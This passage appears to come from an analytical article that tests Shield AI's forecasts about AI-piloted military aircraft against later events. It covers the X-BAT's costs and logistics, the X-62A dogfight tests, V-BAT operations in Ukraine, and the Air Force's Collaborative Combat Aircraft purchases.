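Ryan argues for X-BAT mainly because missiles threaten airfields. Harris says the United States loses more aircraft on the ground than in the air in "all of our wargames". Brandon says it lost billions of dollars' worth of aircraft parked on runways in the opening days of the conflict with Iran. China could also keep American fighters out of a Pacific war by attacking the tankers that refuel them. An aircraft that takes off from a small island or a ship could start closer to the fighting and might not need a tanker. Brandon says X-BAT could also move every 15 to 30 minutes, leaving no fixed target to hit.

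Mike Holmes, a retired general who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, agrees that doing without runways would be useful. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that trucks hiding X-BATs around the Philippines would also need deliveries of fuel and weapons. This is a serious problem for affordable mass, because every extra aircraft needs supplies. A hundred X-BATs with two large weapons each would use up to 200 weapons in one round of flights. Moving the trucks every half hour to make them harder for the enemy to find would also make resupply harder.

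The best answer is to put X-BATs on ships. Holmes and Heather Penney, a researcher at the Mitchell Institute air power think tank, see a clear benefit for the Navy because its destroyers and amphibious ships already carry fuel and munitions. Harris says one large amphibious ship could hold 60 X-BATs. This solves much of the problem at sea but does little for an air force that wants to operate from scattered sites on land.

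Penney also doubts that X-BAT will land reliably in wind, because its wings will act like a sail as it descends. She said that landing in more than about two knots of wind would be "an amazing technical feat". Shield AI has some relevant experience, since its much smaller V-BAT also lands on its tail and Harris worked on landing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which has no wings.

Even if the landings work, X-BAT may not save as much money as Shield AI suggests. Harris says it will offer something like an F-35's capability at a tenth of the life-cycle cost, which includes buying and running the aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the F-35A's running costs at $34,000 an hour, or $272 million over 8,000 flight hours in 30 years. The purchase price brings the total to $372 million. An X-BAT that flew equally often at a tenth of the hourly cost would need about $9 million to run over its ten-year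 design life. Its total, including the purchase price, would be $36 million for ten years, compared with the F-35A's $372 million for 30.

The X-BAT's total of $36 million is about a tenth of the F-35's, but it covers only a third as many years. Three X-BATs in succession would cost $108 million, or 29% as much as the F-35. Keeping some in storage could lower the cost, since they carry no pilots who need practice, though Harris also wants them to fly often in exercises.

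The purchase price could rise as well. Shield AI expected to need about $1 billion to make X-BAT ready for operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025). That comes to $10 million per aircraft if the company builds 100, or $1 million if it builds 1,000. The company has suggested a fleet of hundreds to low thousands, according to Fox and Lion's *Shield AI X-BAT Drone Targets U.S. Navy Capability by 2029* (2026), which summarises a TWZ report. It also plans to build several launch vehicles for every aircraft. Penney thinks the Air Force should let the Navy pay for development and buy X-BAT later if it proves effective, because the Air Force can't afford everything it already wants.

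China could also respond by building even more aircraft. Brandon says that China has two to three times the industrial capacity of the United States and that America can't match its production alone. He would rely on allies such as Japan and South Korea, whose factories, combined with America's, probably have more capacity than China's. That would help most with simple drones, which many factories could learn to build. It would help less with X-BAT, which needs a fighter engine, because the only suppliers Harris named were GE and Pratt & Whitney.

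## How far have AI-piloted aircraft spread since he made these forecasts?

By late 2026, AI pilots had flown a fighter in tests and had flown small reconnaissance drones in a war. The US Air Force had ordered its first AI-piloted combat jets but was still testing them.

### From a simulator to a real F-16

Heron Systems became well known in August 2020, before Shield AI bought it, by winning the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to the tournament, where their programs flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range, using only guns. Heron's program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. Gregory Allen, who worked at the Pentagon at the time, told Tseng at CSIS that the result was a wake-up call for generals and fighter pilots.

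The rules helped the software. It always knew exactly where its opponent was, which real radar and cameras can't always provide. It also took head-on shots that pilots avoid in training because the two jets could collide, since a collision in a simulator does no real harm.

Dogfighting is also the kind of task that suits a machine. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, Sweeney (2025) cites four American officers who found that machines do better than people at simpler tasks but get worse faster as complexity rises, where complexity roughly means many variables or unclear rules. A dogfight is very fast, but it has one opponent and a clear goal. Deciding whether an unidentified jet near a border is hostile can take longer and still be much harder for software. Sweeney thinks talk of autonomous swarms has outpaced the technology, but acknowledges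 that a breakthrough would raise how much complexity machines can handle.

In December 2022, AI software flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other planes, at Edwards Air Force Base. Shield AI was one of several organisations whose software flew it. The first live dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. DARPA said the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't say who won.

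Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A's front seat during a later dogfight, as Copp (2024) reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*. The jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour, subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity in its turns, and came within 1,000 feet of its opponent. By then the X-62A had flown about two dozen such fights, and some versions of the software were beating human pilots.

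Two dozen flights is a small number for judging safety. Even if none had a dangerous failure, we could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen on fewer than about 12% of flights. The engineers were also testing different versions of the software, so we can conclude even less about any one version.

Tseng told CSIS in 2025 that Shield AI had aimed to fly an F-16 with an AI pilot by 2022 and hold a live dogfight in 2023, and that it met both goals. The dates are right, but an account given afterwards doesn't show that he predicted them. In September 2020 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, publicly set a 2024 target for a real-world contest between full-scale aircraft, which would follow from the AlphaDogfight work. The live dogfight took place about a year ahead of that target. Shield AI deserves only part of the credit, because DARPA and the Air Force ran the programme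 and other developers also supplied software.

### Putting Hivemind on more aircraft

Shield AI reports that Hivemind has run on more than 30 platforms. That is good evidence that the company can adapt the software, but a small multirotor drone counts the same as an F-16 in that total. The total also doesn't show how many of those platforms a military uses regularly.

In the latest example, Honeywell Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, flew a small multirotor drone autonomously after six weeks of work with Hivemind, instead of an estimated 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). In a demonstration on 8 July, the drone took off, followed a planned route, went around a no-fly zone and came back. Honeywell then spent three months training its own software to recognise and track targets. In October, one drone found a target and sent the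 target's location to a second drone, which flew there and delivered a payload.

The six weeks was measured, but the 54 weeks is an estimate of how long the job would otherwise have taken. Both numbers come from the companies, which want to sell the result. Still, the project supports Ryan's argument that good tools let other firms build AI pilots without starting from scratch. It doesn't show that people with ordinary skills can do it, since Honeywell already had an autonomy team.

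### V-BAT in Ukraine

Jamming defeated the first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine in 2022. Tseng said the company had suspected that the drones lacked some of the capabilities they needed but wasn't sure.

The company tried again in 2024 with V-BATs that could fly without GPS and with very poor communications. On the first attempt, the aircraft flew 60 kilometres the wrong way. The Ukrainians' own jamming, which they use to protect against Russian attacks, reached much closer to the ground than they had told Shield AI to expect. People from Shield AI and the Ukrainian side chased the aircraft with a laptop, found it circling, and landed it in a field of sunflowers.

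After the quick software fix, the V-BAT's next mission worked. It found a Russian SA-11 air defence system far behind the front and calculated its position precisely enough for the Ukrainians to hit it. By June 2025, V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in Ukraine entirely without GPS. Tseng said many of these led to successful strikes on important targets.

This is the best evidence that Shield AI's technology works in a war. Journalists have reported separately that V-BATs were operating in Ukraine, but the number of sorties and the claim about strikes come from Tseng. The sorties are mainly evidence that a V-BAT can navigate and find things under jamming, not that several V-BATs can fight as a team.

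The scale was also small. The 170 sorties from August 2024 to June 2025 average about one every two days, in a country that was aiming to build more than 4,000 drones a day. Most of those drones don't have an AI pilot. A person usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, while many long-range drones follow a route entered before launch. Some small drones carry software that takes over for the last stretch, once a person has picked the target. The software doesn't plan the mission, but it helps when jamming cuts the link near the ground.

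So the huge number of drones in Ukraine supports Tseng's argument for affordable mass much more than his forecast about AI.

### Do Hivemind-assisted weapons hit 75% of the time?

In June 2026 Tseng told Aviation Week that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. This would be impressive for small attack drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small video-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets.

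But the 75% figure comes from the seller, and there is no public data to check it against. Its precision also depends on how many shots it covers. Three hits out of four would be consistent with a true rate from about 20% to 99%, while 75 out of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 65–83%. An expensive guided munition might also hit more often than a cheap drone even without Hivemind. The most useful comparison would be the same weapon with and without the software, against similar targets and similar jamming.

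### What has the US Air Force bought?

The Air Force picked Shield AI as a software supplier for CCA in February 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*). In June it awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 jet and to Anduril for the FQ-44 jet (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It is buying the software separately, under contracts with six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first six months of development.

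Shield AI's place isn't secure. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said that two companies or even one would advance to the second six-month phase, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The first phase should end around mid-December 2026, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The losing companies could still sell software licences to the Air Force during the six-year contract.

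These contracts support Tseng's view that an AI pilot can be a product sold separately from the aircraft. But they also make Hivemind easier to replace. All the suppliers have to follow a government-owned design standard so that the Air Force can move software from one jet to another. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

The aircraft are in early production and testing. Matt Ryan (2026) reported in AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril's first Ohio-built FQ-44 had left the production line by the end of July. Stassis (2026) reported in *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* that Creech Air Force Base received an FQ-42 on 18 September for testing rather than combat. By April, the FQ-44 had carried air-to-air missiles in tests without firing them, according to Army Recognition.

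An FQ-42 prototype crashed shortly after take-off that month. General Atomics stopped test flights for about six weeks and resumed them in May with a software fix. That is much slower than the V-BAT's 24-hour fix in Ukraine, which was made during a war rather than during peacetime testing in California.

### How much of the fleet could be AI-piloted?

The Air Force has raised its CCA targets quickly. It originally planned for 100 by 2029, according to *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). With the June contracts, it aimed for at least 150 by the end of the decade. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of 500 by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000. It also wants 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper, according to Trevithick's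 *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In* (2026).

These numbers are large compared with the crewed fleet. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that it had roughly 1,300 combat-coded fighters, meaning those assigned to combat units rather than to training or testing. If that number held, 150 CCAs would make up about 10% of the combined fleet, 500 would make up 28%, and 1,000 would make up 43%. Counting bombers would lower these shares slightly. In late 2026 the share is close to zero, because the CCAs delivered so far are for testing.

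The Air Force would need much more money from Congress to reach 500 jets. CCA funding was $891 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Air Force asked for $1.431 billion for 2027, an increase of 61%. Helfrich said the price is classified but each jet costs less than roughly $30 million. At $30 million each, 500 jets would cost $15 billion. Six years of funding at the 2027 level would total only $8.6 billion, and some of that would probably go to development. Production capacity seems to be less of a problem, since a new CCA production line can make 150 aircraft a year, according to Aerospace America.

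The Air Force still wants more fighters but will have difficulty getting them, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Outlines New Fighter Goals, May Eye Bombers, CCAs For Help*. It isn't buying CCAs to replace crewed fighters, but if it struggles to buy enough crewed jets, CCAs may make up a larger share of the fleet than planners intended.

### Replicator missed its target

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

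Some of those weren't AI-piloted in any strong sense either. Replicator's purchases included the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone whose operator watches its video and can call off the strike.

Two months before the deadline, Allen asked Tseng at CSIS whether Replicator and CCA had changed the Pentagon's position. Tseng saw "a lot of positive momentum." He was right about CCA, but Replicator's purchases fell far behind what was announced. Since its systems were much simpler than a jet, that is a reason to doubt that the Air Force will have 500 CCAs by 2032.

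### Has X-BAT flown?

X-BAT hadn't flown by early December 2026. A month earlier, Shield AI had shown the first prototype and planned a first flight before the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight*. Brandon Tseng has since said that the company is running the engine in Kansas and will first test the aircraft on a tether. Shield AI now expects it to fly free in February or March 2027, as Newdick and Seck (2026) reported in *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight*. Brandon said he would be happy if the first flight rose two inches off the ground. That could still happen in 2026, but it would show very little about whether X-BAT can switch between vertical and forward flight.

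Money is less of an immediate obstacle. *X-BAT Accelerating Toward First Flight with New Funding* (Satam, 2026) reports that new funding from the US Navy and Shield AI has brought the announced investment to $400 million. That is 40% of the roughly $1 billion the company expected to need.

Brandon wants an early version ready for operations in 2029, with production increasing the same year. That would leave less than three years after the first free flight. General Atomics and Anduril took 26 months to go from development contracts in 2024 to production contracts, and their jets take off from runways. Shield AI also expects to change the hardware and software after the first tests, so 2029 looks optimistic.

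### China and other countries

The X-62A's operators told Copp in 2024 that there was no sign of China testing AI pilots like theirs outside a simulator. But Chinese researchers had reported in 2023 that a small AI-controlled drone beat a remotely piloted one in a real dogfight. China also displayed several kinds of uncrewed combat jet at a parade in September 2025, though a parade can't show how well they fly themselves. In Europe, software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in 2025 with a safety pilot on board. Australia's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in December 2025. The Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs with the United States, according to Air Combat Command.
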